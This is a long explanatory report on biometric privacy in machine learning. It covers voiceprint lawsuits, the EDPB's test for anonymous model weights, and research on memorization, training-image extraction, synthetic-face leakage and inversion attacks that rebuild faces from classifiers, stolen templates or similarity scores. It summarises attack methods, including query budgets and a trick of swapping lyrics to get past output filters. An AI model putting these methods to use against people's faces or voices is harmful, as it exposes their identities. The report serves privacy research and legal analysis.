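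The reply about missing proof is hard for outsiders to answer. A narrator can show that her audiobooks are online, but not that a company trained on them. Kaamel lists records that would settle the matter, such as dataset inventories, licences and scraping logs, and notes that developers or their suppliers generally hold them. The plaintiffs can demand these records only if the case survives the motion to dismiss, in which the defence argues that they should lose because they don't have them. Still, judges have a reason to require some facts, since otherwise anyone whose voice is online could sue every company that makes a speech model.

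Google made the other reply in more detail in a related case. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026) mentions three similar suits by independent musicians, against Google and the music generators Suno and Uncharted Labs. The musicians suing Google object to its music generator Lyria. In its motion of 8 June, Google (2026) argued that a voiceprint must isolate what is distinctive about one person's voice and be capable of identifying that person. Google said that, by the musicians' own account, it had anonymised the recordings, chopped them up and mixed them together for training. It also pointed out that a model can learn to sing as a baritone or a soprano without measuring any particular singer.

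Google then cited a related model, Magenta RealTime, whose 800 million parameters it published in June 2025. It argued that anyone can download and inspect them, yet the musicians had not found "a single voiceprint" in the model or one speaker recognisable from its output. This is a reasonable point against plaintiffs who say the voices are in the model, because they could have tried to extract one before suing. But their failure to present an example does not show that nobody could produce one, and a voiceprint would not necessarily appear as a separate item in the weights. Lyria is also a different model, so it would need its own test.

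Google also cited *Zellmer* to argue that, even if it had extracted voiceprints, the musicians had not shown that these could identify them. That comparison is less convincing for people whose voices are already public. Zellmer was anonymous to Facebook because it had no labelled sample of him. Carol Marin is a well-known broadcaster with years of recordings online under her own name, which anyone could use as labelled samples. If Google did compute an embedding of her voice, it would be easy to link it to her name.

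Courts might decide these cases without ruling on these questions. Google argues first that the musicians licensed their music to YouTube. In September 2026, a judge dismissed the claims against Meta in a separate California suit over voiceprints because the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). Yelovets wrote on 20 October that the allegations in the nine suits "remain unproven".

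### When a model counts as anonymous in Europe

In 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, whether a model's weights contain personal data. The EDPB answered in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The answer determines whether the GDPR applies to a model, because the GDPR does not cover anonymous weights. Even a company that broke the law in training a model could make it anonymous and then run it lawfully, as long as running it involved no personal data.

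Some models can never count as anonymous. If a developer tunes a speech generator on one person's recordings to mimic their voice, the EDPB treats the model as personal data because its purpose is to provide information about that person. The EDPB says regulators must assess other models case by case, because information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. Someone may still be able to recover that information, even though its mathematical form looks nothing like the original.

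The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting training subjects' personal data directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of someone obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, which depends on cost, time, what other information people have, and the available technology and how it is developing. The EDPB also refers to older guidance on whether a person could single someone out in the data, link records about them or infer something new about them, and it mentions membership inference, which means deciding whether a given example was in the training data.

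The legal test covers the five parts of a guarantee fairly well. It addresses reproduction and membership disclosure, and it protects the training subjects. The attacker's access depends on how the developer releases the model. The evidence consists of documents and tests, though the EDPB cautions that passing a test against known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks. If the regulator is not satisfied, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

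The EDPB does not say how small a probability counts as "insignificant", a term that comes from rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. Suppose a model's training data cover ten million people, and each of them has a one-in-a-million chance that somebody extracts their photograph. On average, ten people would lose their privacy, although the risk to each looks negligible. The EDPB does say that the likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", so an average over the whole dataset is not enough if some people's pictures are much easier to extract than others'.

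Whether the same weights pass can also depend on who has access to them. The EDPB considers that an internal model only employees can access needs less testing than a public one, which unknown people can attack by unknown methods. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025, holding that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone, because a recipient may have no realistic way to find out whom they concern. A developer that tests a model for internal use and then publishes the weights would have to assess it again.

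The opinion does not analyse the GDPR's rules on special categories of data, which include biometric data, such as face and voice data, when it is processed to identify someone uniquely. It only reminds regulators that those rules exist and quotes a Court of Justice ruling on mixed datasets. Under that ruling, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when it collects them, a single sensitive item makes processing the whole set unlawful unless an exception applies. So a finding that a face recogniser's weights are anonymous would not mean that the company was allowed to train it.

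The other gap is that a network like FaceNet can still match the faces of people who were not in the training data. The EDPB acknowledges that developers often build models to make inferences about new people, but how well a model does this is not part of its test. The GDPR protects those people later, when somebody photographs them and runs a search, because the photograph and the result are personal data whether or not the weights are.

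One phrase in the opinion could unintentionally close this gap. Under the opinion, regulators should check that no model output relates to the people whose data trained the model. Suppose a training subject walks past a camera years later, and the model matches the new picture to another recent one. The output relates to a training subject, so on a literal reading the model is not anonymous. But the match would have worked equally well if that person had never been in the training data. The EDPB's summary of the test refers to obtaining training subjects' data from queries, and it makes more sense to read that phrase as meaning information the model retained from training.

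### One model under both tests

Suppose a company trains a network that can recognise faces and puts it in a photo app, where it only picks out the sharpest picture of each face. The Texas exemption probably applies, because nobody uses or deploys the system to identify a specific individual. Whether Illinois law applies depends on what the company does with the embeddings.

| What the company does | Texas exemption for AI | Illinois Act |
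|---|---|---|
| Keeps the weights but never runs the model | applies | depends on whether the weights contain training subjects' identifiers |
| Computes embeddings of strangers and deletes them at once | applies | not covered, on the evidence in *Zellmer* |
| Stores embeddings beside account names but never compares them | applies | probably covered, on the reasoning in *Delgado* |
| Searches a gallery for a person | fails, unless the purpose is security or fighting crime | covered |

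The tests give the most clearly different results for the company that stores embeddings beside names. It has harmed nobody yet, and a purpose test does not restrict it. But a new owner, police who request its files, or a thief could turn those files into a face search engine within a day, and by then it would be too late to ask for consent. The Illinois Act requires consent before the company builds the collection. This means even a company with no interest in identifying anyone must get written permission from everyone in its users' photographs or change how its app works.

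The network is identical in every row, so the answer in Illinois depends on whether the company keeps embeddings and whether it has names for them. These facts are easier to check than anything about the weights. An auditor can confirm, for example, that an app deletes its embeddings. But checking them works only until the company publishes the weights. BIPA would apply to a commercial user who downloads the weights and builds a gallery, but probably not to the publisher, because under several rulings cited in Google's motion, a company must take some active step to obtain an identifier.

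The EDPB's test might give yet another answer. The weights would be anonymous if the risk of anyone extracting the training photographs was insignificant, even if the network matched strangers almost perfectly. An age estimator that leaked a few training pictures would fail the test, although it might be much worse at recognising anyone.

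## Training images and recordings that a model can reproduce

The narrators suing Google say their voices are in its models' weights. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting training subjects' data from it is insignificant. Both the narrators' claim and the EDPB's standard depend on memorization, which is a model's retention of information about particular training examples beyond what it learned about people in general.

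### Memorization and extraction

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorization by comparing two training runs, one with an example and one without it. A classifier has memorized the example's label if it predicts that label after the first run but would be unlikely to after the second. Since training involves chance, the measure is a difference between two probabilities:

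memorization of an example = P(correct on it after training with it) − P(correct on it after training without it).

Suppose a model predicts people's occupations from portraits, and one portrait shows a beekeeper in evening dress. If 95 of 100 models trained with this portrait label it correctly, but only 10 of 100 trained without it do, its score is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. A portrait of a nurse in uniform might score 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, because models can learn about uniforms from portraits of other nurses. For an image generator, the score instead compares how often models output a near copy of the image.

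This definition can miss memorization when the training data contain duplicates. If there are 100 copies of a photograph, removing one barely changes the model, so each copy scores close to zero even if the model reproduces the photograph perfectly. Measuring what a model has retained about a person requires comparing it with a model trained without any data that shows that person.

Extraction means getting a model to output a training example or a near copy of it. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) defines an image as extractable if an efficient procedure can produce a picture within a small distance of it without being given the image. The distance is the square root of the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every pixel value in a copy is off by 0.1, the distance is 0.1.

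Extraction depends on the attacker's skill and patience as well as on the model, so a model can retain a photograph that nobody has yet extracted. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes memorization as a property of the whole range of a model's outputs, in which particular training data have an unusually high probability. That probability can still be small. If a model produces a copy once in 100,000 pictures, an auditor who generates 1,000 has about a 1% chance of seeing it.

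### Why models memorize

Duplication in the training data is the best-documented cause of a model reproducing an image. Training adjusts the model's weights to fit each example, so a photograph that appears 100 times affects them 100 times.

Rarity can have the same effect. Feldman argued that many datasets have a long tail of unusual cases, and that a model may need to memorize these to be as accurate as possible. If only one training photograph shows a certain facial difference, the model can learn to handle similar faces only from that photograph. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, mislabelled and low-quality examples in the tail look the same during training as valuable ones, so the model memorizes both.

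Feldman's theory is about the labels that classifiers predict and may not apply to generators. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) argues that diffusion models, a major type of image generator, memorize typical examples more readily than unusual ones. An unusual face is therefore not always most at risk.

The third cause is large capacity relative to the data. The version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that Nasr and colleagues attacked had 890 million parameters and was trained on 160 million images, which is fewer than six parameters per image. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, so the model cannot have stored all its training pictures in detail, but it had ample room to store a few.

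### Copies from image generators

Early evidence about faces came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pair a generator with a second network that learns to distinguish its pictures from real ones. In *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces*, Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021) trained GANs on photographs of known people. Using other photographs, they trained a classifier to recognise 8,631 people, including everyone in the GANs' training data. They generated about 17,000 faces, had the classifier assign each one to a person, and flagged anyone who was assigned more than 20 faces.

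For a generator trained on 40,000 photographs of 111 people, the test flagged 59 people, 41 of whom were training subjects. Random guesses would have been right about once in 77. With 880 people in the training data, only 3 of 21 flagged people were training subjects, little better than chance.

Training on many people gave less protection to those who had more pictures than the rest. In another run, the training data contained 2,000 people with 20 pictures each and 80 people with 300 each. The test flagged 32 people, 18 of them from the group of 80. The generated faces had new poses and lighting, so the generator had retained what these people looked like without copying any one photograph.

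Nasr and colleagues tested whether diffusion models reproduce their training images. These models learn to remove random noise from pictures, then generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. The researchers took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in total. Different starting noise normally produces different pictures, so if at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected a memorized image and compared it with the training data.

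"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" reports 94 copies within a distance of 0.15 of the training images, and a check by eye brought the total to 109. A recognisable person was the main subject of 58% of the extracted images. For example, the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, produced an almost exact copy of her photograph.

The team also searched for outliers that the model had memorized, where outliers are the images that differ most from the rest of the training data. They ran both searches on Imagen too, a larger Google model with a smaller training set.

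| Model | Training images targeted | Images recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated | 109 |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 strongest outliers | 0 |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 |
| Imagen | 500 strongest outliers | 3 |

Imagen reproduced only three outliers, but each had appeared just once in the training data, so a picture can be at risk even if it has no duplicates.

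These counts leave out faces that a model reproduces in new pictures. When Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognisable one that was not close to any training image, so they did not count it. That rule may be right for a copyright owner, but a new picture may do as much harm as a copy to a person worried about being recognised.

### What has changed since 2023

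In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) matched the earlier attack with several orders of magnitude less computation and extracted images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4.

Newer types of image generator can also reproduce their training images. Autoregressive image models build a picture in steps, predicting each from the earlier ones, much as a chatbot writes text. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, extracted 698 training images from one such model, VAR-d30, and found these models much more vulnerable than diffusion models that produce pictures of similar quality.

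Small training sets are a further concern, because many people now fine-tune a published image generator on a few pictures, often of one person, and share the resulting weights online. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a method for recovering those pictures from the shared weights, and a set with so few people gives each of them little anonymity.

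*Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) tested open video models with 500 captions from the most duplicated clips in a training set. It measured copied content separately from copied motion. The distinction matters for biometrics because a generated video that changes a person's face but keeps their walk could still identify them.

*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) reports that few developers measure memorization, and that it increases in audio diffusion models as training sets shrink. *Hearing the Whispers* (2026) studied text-to-speech models fine-tuned on particular voices, using membership inference to test whether a given speaker or recording was in the training data. Given one training recording and one other recording, the test would score the training recording higher at least 80% of the time on all three models. Some kinds of speech were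 more exposed than others. This is good evidence that the models retained something about individual recordings, but it does not show that anyone can recover those recordings.

Many speech generators take a short sample of a voice along with the text, and can imitate speakers who were never in the training data. This makes an imitated voice weaker evidence in the lawsuits than a reproduced photograph, because if a narrator supplies a sample, the sample alone may explain a good imitation. The evidence would be stronger if the model produced her voice without any sample and a similar model trained without her recordings did not.

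### Memories in models that output no pictures

Many vision models output only embeddings. To find out what these retain, Meta researchers developed a test for "déjà vu memorization". *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (Meehan, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) applies it to self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled pictures, typically by giving different crops of the same picture similar embeddings.

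Researchers trained two models on separate parts of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled pictures. They then took a picture from the first model's training set and kept only a piece of the background, such as a patch of water. Using the first model's embeddings, they found the most similar pictures in a third, public part of the collection and guessed the missing object from their labels. If those pictures were all labelled "black swan", that was the guess. They repeated the test with the second model, which had never trained on that picture. If both guesses were right, the background was probably enough to identify the object, as a basketball court suggests a basketball. If only the first model's guess was right, that model had probably memorized the picture.

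For a model called VICReg, the first guess was right and the second wrong for more than 15% of pictures. The opposite happened for less than 5%, which indicates how often such a difference arises by luck. Meehan and colleagues concluded that VICReg had memorized at least 10% of its training set. Longer training made memorization much worse, but a standard check for overfitting did not detect it.

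In *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024) adapted the test to CLIP, a model that gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings. For a training caption, they retrieved the closest public pictures and counted the objects these shared with the caption's training picture. Memorization fell as the training set grew from 1 million to 50 million pairs, but a small group of pictures remained strongly memorized.

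The researchers at Meta then found a way to test published models without training a second one. In *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (2024), Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues report that open models typically memorize less than similar models trained on part of the same data. But their methods for deciding what can be inferred from a picture's background agreed on only about 40% of individual pictures. The test is therefore more reliable for comparing models than for determining whether a model has memorized a particular person's photograph.

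None of these experiments measured whether a model can reveal whose face was in a picture. Meehan and colleagues used a version of ImageNet with blurred faces. Jayaraman and colleagues counted objects, so a crowd of strangers and a family portrait would both be recorded as containing "person". *Captured by Captions* (2025) also criticizes object counting for missing other visual information. Still, a model that links a patch of water to one particular swan might also link a living room to its owner's face.

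### Synthetic faces that resemble real people

Face generators are trained on real faces and may reproduce them, which is a risk for developers who hope to avoid the problem by training face recognisers on generated people. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, compared every picture in six synthetic datasets with every picture used to train the generators. They inspected the 1,500 most similar pairs for each dataset and found several that all their observers agreed showed the same person.

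Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel also found that almost every synthetic picture matched some training picture at a false match rate of one in 10,000. Chance could explain this. Two of the generators they tested were trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 face photographs, and at that rate an invented face would match seven of them on average. They warn against measuring leakage by similarity scores alone. Many of their highest-scoring pairs showed young children, who are hard for both software and people to tell apart, and some did not show faces.

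Looking at the pairs does not fully solve this, because the closest of many millions of pairs may include real lookalikes. To allow for this, *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (2026) measured how similar 69,372 generated faces were to 57,094 real ones, and how similar different real people were to each other.

*Beyond Real Faces* (2025) found that most synthetic faces in the datasets it tested were well separated from real ones. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) note that leakage is concentrated in a small fraction of images. They also showed that traces of a dataset can survive two rounds of training. They trained 11 face recognisers, each on a different synthetic dataset, and tried to infer the source datasets from the embeddings. They identified the synthetic dataset every time and a real dataset behind it 6 times out of 11. Random guesses among their seven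 real datasets would have been right about twice. This method reveals where a company's data came from, but doesn't show which people were in the data.

### How far the low rates reassure

The known extraction attacks would probably fail for most people in a large training set. Even among the 350,000 most duplicated images, Nasr and colleagues recovered only about one in 3,200, and most of the recovered images had at least 100 copies in the training data. A photograph with 100 copies online is usually easy to find without a model. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier attacks relied on captions, access to the training set or other aids, and that models without text prompts are harder to attack.

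But a low overall rate does not limit the risk to each person. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) argues that averages hide the most vulnerable examples, such as outliers and mislabelled pictures. The search for outliers in Stable Diffusion found no copies, but even if those 10,000 images had been a random sample, that result would only support a rate below about 3 in 10,000. Among 160 million images, the same attack could still recover up to about 48,000.

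Some pictures also seem inherently easier to memorize. Nasr and colleagues recovered 1,280 images from diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and 361 from a GAN. The two groups had 244 images in common, compared with about 10 expected by chance. A company that reports only an average could therefore satisfy most of the people in its training data while the same few remain exposed in one model after another.

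### Deduplication and output filters

The simplest defence is to remove duplicates before training. Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 duplicates from the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, and the number of images they could extract fell by 23%, from 1,280 to 986. They expect a larger effect for models like Stable Diffusion, where reproduction is more closely tied to duplication. However, Webster still extracted images from systems whose developers had removed duplicates. Many were what Webster calls template verbatims, near copies in which part of the picture varies.

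Deduplication removes copies of the same photograph, but it would keep 300 different photographs of the same person. It therefore probably would not have protected the over-represented people in the experiment by Webster and colleagues. A developer could limit the number of pictures per person, but sorting millions of unlabelled pictures by person requires face recognition, which would create the identifiers that biometric laws regulate.

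Changes to training can also reduce memorization. When Jayaraman and colleagues hid a random 30% of the words in each caption, one measure of memorization in CLIP fell from 9.1% to 3.4%, while accuracy on a standard test fell from 25.2% to 24.1%. The reduction was worth the small loss in accuracy, but some memorization remained. To bound memorization for everyone, training would have to limit how much any one person's data can change the weights, as differential privacy does.

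Output filters act later, withholding results too close to the training data. The creators of DCFace, one of the six synthetic datasets, removed generated faces above a similarity threshold, but Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel still found training subjects' faces in it. A stricter filter would block invented faces that match a training subject by chance, and in a large dataset nearly all invented faces could do so. The company also has to keep the training faces, or templates of them, for as long as the filter runs.

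Filters that look for exact copies are easier to run, but they miss altered copies. The music tutorial describes attacks on song generators in which the user replaces lyrics with words that sound the same. The filter lets the new lyrics through because they no longer match the original text, but the model still produces the memorized song.

Other methods change how the model generates output. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) proposes a way to steer an image generator away from memorized pictures, and *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) does something similar for sound. The audio method reduced copying by Stable Audio Open in a test on 60 examples that the researchers had chosen as likely to trigger memorization.

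Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without these methods or output filters. According to the paper on personalised diffusion models, such safeguards therefore do not weaken its attack.

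## Rebuilding faces from classifiers and stored embeddings

A model that doesn't output pictures can still reveal faces, because an attacker can search for an input that would produce a known output. Researchers use the term inversion for two such attacks. Model inversion starts from a classifier trained to name particular people and searches for a face that the classifier assigns to one of those names, so it threatens the people in the training data. Template inversion threatens anyone whose face embedding, or template, a company stores. It uses a decoder, a network that turns embeddings into pictures, to produce a face with nearly the same embedding as the stored one.

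### Searching for the face behind a name

Suppose a company trains a classifier to recognise its 500 employees. Given a photograph, it outputs 500 probabilities, one per person. An attacker who wants to see employee c could start from random pixels and keep changing them in whatever way raises the probability of c. This produces unrealistic images, as Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, point out. Modern attacks therefore search only among pictures that a face generator can make:

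choose z to minimise −log P(c | G(z)) + λ · R(z).

Here z is a list of numbers that the attacker can vary, and G(z) is the picture the generator makes from it. P(c | G(z)) is the probability the classifier assigns to that picture being employee c. Its negative logarithm is 4.6 when the probability is 1% and 0.01 when it is 99%, so minimising it means finding a face that the classifier labels as employee c with high probability. R(z) is a penalty for unrealistic pictures, and λ is the penalty's weight.

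The attack gets the general appearance of faces from the generator and the features particular to c from the classifier. Many experiments use a generator trained on FFHQ to attack classifiers trained on FaceScrub or CelebA, two collections of celebrity photographs. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), nobody in FFHQ appears in either collection. A good likeness must therefore come from the classifier, but the generator may have invented details such as skin texture.

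Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart showed in 2015 that a face classifier's confidence scores could be enough to reconstruct a recognisable face. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the early results as often blurry. In 2020, *The Secret Revealer*, by Yuheng Zhang, Ruoxi Jia and colleagues, introduced a generator trained on public pictures. The usual test today is a 2022 attack called PPA. It draws many random values of the generator's input z, keeps those that give the target the highest probability, and improves them in small steps, which requires the classifier's weights. It then keeps the faces that still score well after random changes to the picture.

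The search also requires the model to have an output for each person. A model that estimates age has no such outputs, so searching it for "40 years old" would return a face that doesn't depict any particular person.

### Defences that mislead the attack

The usual measure of success is attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a second classifier, trained on the same people, assigns to the target. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested whether published defences still work after small changes to PPA. The researchers replaced PPA's loss function, the quantity it minimises, and made its initial steps ten times larger. Attack accuracy rose from 82% to 97% against an undefended FaceScrub classifier, from 40% to 87% against a defence called Trap-MID, and from 11% to 69% against another called NegLS. Attack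 accuracy was at least 46% against every practical defence they tested on FaceScrub.

*Confidently Wrong*, by Zhang and colleagues, helps explain why such defences fail. It found that three of them make a classifier overconfident about strangers. The average probability the classifier gave to its best guess for a stranger's face was 0.42 without a defence and between 0.60 and 0.90 with one. The search starts from strangers' faces, so it soon reaches one that the classifier is almost certain is the target, and then stalls because that probability can barely rise further. When Zhang and colleagues softened a defended classifier's probabilities without changing which person ranked first, attack accuracy rose from 29% to 84%. An attacker with the weights could also soften the probabilities.

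These defences also harm people outside the training data. A defended classifier at the company's front door might misidentify a visitor as an employee with high confidence.

Zhang and colleagues recommend Mixup instead, which trains the classifier on blends of two pictures and their labels. On FaceScrub, it cut PPA's accuracy from 86% to 11% without raising the classifier's confidence about strangers. But Smith and colleagues modified PPA, raising its accuracy against their own Mixup classifier from 49% to 91%. The two classifiers may have used different amounts of blending, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, Zhang and colleagues' classifier needs to be tested against the stronger attack before anyone relies on the 11% figure.

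Smith and colleagues also found that classifiers leak more if they are good at resisting adversarial examples, which are pictures slightly altered to cause a wrong answer. This is plausibly because these classifiers rely on visible features, such as the shape of the nose, which a reconstruction also needs. One classifier, deliberately trained to rely on patterns people cannot see, held even the stronger attacks to 6%. However, tiny changes to a picture easily fool it, so it is a research tool and not a practical defence.

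### Reconstructions that do not look like the target

Both classifiers can identify a reconstruction as the target even when it doesn't resemble that person. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, rescored attacks in 27 set-ups to find out how often this happens. They showed Google's Gemini 2.0 each reconstruction beside four real photographs of the target and asked whether the reconstruction and the photographs showed the same person. PPA, IF-GMI and PLG-MI in the table below are attacks of the kind described above.

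| Attack and target faces | Pictures used to train the generator | Second classifier names the target | Gemini sees the same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FaceScrub | FFHQ photographs | 91% | 28% |
| IF-GMI, FaceScrub | FFHQ photographs | 96% | 34% |
| IF-GMI, FaceScrub | MetFaces, faces from works of art | 73% | 2% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | FFHQ photographs | 89% | 48% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | other CelebA photographs | 99% | 74% |

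Attack accuracy greatly understates how much the generator affects resemblance. When the generator was trained on faces from works of art, the second classifier classified nearly three in four reconstructions as the target, but Gemini rated hardly any of them as resembling the target.

Ho and colleagues then examined PPA's failures, the reconstructions that did not resemble the target. The second classifier still classified 89% of them as the target. When they paired real photographs of strangers with randomly chosen targets, the classifier matched only 0.9% of the photographs to their assigned targets. The search had apparently found patterns that both classifiers respond to but people do not see. This is likely when both classifiers have learned the same task from the same photographs.

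Gemini makes mistakes too. Four people judged each of 300 reconstructions, and at least three of the four agreed on 215 of them. Gemini accepted 95% of those that people accepted, but also 23% of those that people rejected, so its figure of 28% for PPA may be too high.

A second classifier can also miss a real likeness. Smith and colleagues rescored the same reconstructions with a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. PPA's measured accuracy fell from 82% to 46% against the undefended target classifier, but rose from 43% to 90% against a target that was also trained to resist adversarial examples.

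Ho and colleagues argue that published figures overstate leakage, while Smith and colleagues argue that they understate it. Both can be right, because Ho's group improved the scoring and Smith's group improved the attack. The 97% for the stronger attack is still a classifier's score and probably includes faces that resemble nobody. But the reconstructions also moved closer to the target's real photographs as measured by FaceNet, so some of the gain is probably real.

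An average score can also fail to show how much an attack recovers. *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (2025) points out that an attack that recovers the same private picture repeatedly can score as well as one that recovers many different pictures.

The right measure depends on the harm. A reconstructed face that only software matches to the person may be enough to break into an account, though a neighbour would not recognise the person from it.

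### Turning an embedding back into a face

For template inversion, the attacker needs a stolen template and some way to compute embeddings with the recogniser that made it. Call the recogniser E and the decoder D. The attacker collects public photographs, computes the embedding E(x) of each photograph x, and trains the decoder to minimise the average of

‖E(D(E(x))) − E(x)‖² + ‖D(E(x)) − x‖².

D(E(x)) is the face that the decoder makes from the embedding. The first term is the squared distance between that face's embedding and the original embedding, and the second is the squared difference between the pixels of the two pictures. After training, the attacker gives the decoder a stolen template t and gets the picture D(t). Many decoders produce input for a ready-made face generator instead of pixels. Either way, the system learns from public faces to fill in what an embedding leaves out.

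In *LBFTI*, Shen, Gan and Xia (2026) use a decoder of this type that generates the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin separately before combining them. They trained it on FFHQ with templates from ArcFace, a widely used recogniser, and tested it on Labeled Faces in the Wild. At a false match rate of 0.1%, 95% of the reconstructions matched other photographs of the same person, which is harder than matching the photograph used to make the template. On AgeDB, where photographs of one person can be many years apart, 33% matched.

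The paper assumes an attacker who can only send pictures to the recogniser and read the templates. But training on the first term normally requires the recogniser's weights, or those of a substitute. Anyone can download ArcFace's weights, but this requirement would be an obstacle to attacking a company's private network.

These scores are less open to the objection about fooling classifiers. ElasticFace, a recogniser not used to train this decoder, matched 94% of the reconstructions with other photographs. *DiffMI* (2025) argues for this kind of check because a picture that exploits one network's quirks is less likely to fool another. In LBFTI's survey, 85% of participants preferred its reconstructions to those of rival methods. The survey shows which method came closest, but not whether anyone would recognise the person.

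Published weights may contain templates too. Developers train many recognisers, including ArcFace, as classifiers of the people in the training data. *GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reviews training formulas in which the final layer has one list of numbers per person. Training pulls the embeddings of that person's photographs towards the list, which makes it in effect a template of that person. A developer can delete this layer before publishing the weights, because comparing new faces does not require it.

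### Unknown recognisers and similarity scores

A thief may not know which recogniser produced a stolen template. Two recognisers can give the same face completely different numbers, so a decoder trained for one usually fails on the other. *GMoE-FTI*, from the same research group as *LBFTI*, tries to solve this by combining five networks, each trained on templates from a different recogniser, with a classifier that estimates which of the five recognisers' templates the stolen one most resembles.

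The researchers tested the new system on six recognisers that were not used in its training, at a false match rate of 0.1%. Between 25% and 37% of its reconstructions matched the original photograph, and between 15% and 17% matched other photographs of the same person. Four earlier decoders, all trained on ArcFace templates, did little better than chance. With recognisers that were used in training, the new system's reconstructions matched other photographs of the same person 41% to 57% of the time.

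Keeping the recogniser secret may therefore give less protection than companies expect. But the result needs replication. Each of the five networks did no better than chance on unseen recognisers when Shen and colleagues tested it alone, and it is unclear why combining them should work so well. The unseen recognisers were also published research models, and a company's private one might differ more.

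Some attackers need no template. Razzhigaev and colleagues assume a service that compares an uploaded picture with an enrolled person and returns only a similarity score. Their method describes a face as an average face plus different amounts of 1,024 standard variations. It tries a small random change to those amounts and the opposite change, then moves in the direction that scores better. The researchers reconstructed faces using about 40,000 queries to ArcFace for each one, then replaced one photograph in each same-person pair from Labeled Faces in the Wild with its reconstruction. FaceNet, which the attack had not used, correctly judged whether the two images showed the same person in 92% of all pairs, compared with 99% for real photographs and 50% for random guessing.

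Longer searches kept raising ArcFace's score, but FaceNet's score levelled off and could fall, because the search had started to fit ArcFace's quirks instead of the person's face.

The attack in *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) needed only 100 queries about one person, whereas a provider might notice 40,000. A commercial service accepted the reconstructed faces as the enrolled person more than nine times in ten, even at a strict threshold. This rate measures acceptance by the service, not resemblance to the person.

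### Storing a face like a password

Websites usually store hashes of passwords instead of the passwords themselves. A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The same password always gives the same hash, but two photographs of one person give slightly different embeddings and therefore completely different hashes. A fuzzy extractor is a cryptographic method that solves this by correcting small differences before hashing.

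Suppose an embedding were a single number, 37. One type of fuzzy extractor rounds it to the nearest ten, 40, and stores the offset, 3, together with a hash of the original number. If the person's next photograph gives 36, the system adds 3 to get 39, rounds to 40 and subtracts 3 to recover 37, so the hash matches. But anyone who reads the offset knows that the original number ends in 7. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so the offsets can reveal a great deal.

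In *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025) trained an image generator to reconstruct faces from these offsets. They assumed that the attacker had stolen everything in the database and could query the system. Across three versions of an earlier scheme and three face datasets, 61% to 99.8% of reconstructions had embeddings close enough to the original to count as a match. They measured closeness with FaceNet, the same network that had produced the embeddings.

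Their own scheme, Snapper-FE, stores no offset. In the example, it would round 37 to 40 and store only a hash of 40. It divides an embedding into 21 blocks, hashes each one, and accepts a face if at least four blocks match. No attack they tried did better than random guessing. The protection reduces accuracy because two photographs of the same person can round to different values, as 36 and 34 do. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the share of genuine pairs accepted fell from 94.5% to 89.4%, while the false match rate rose from 1.2% to 5.4%. In a separate test with 1,000 people, taking a majority vote over several photographs raised genuine acceptances above 92% and cut false matches below 2%.

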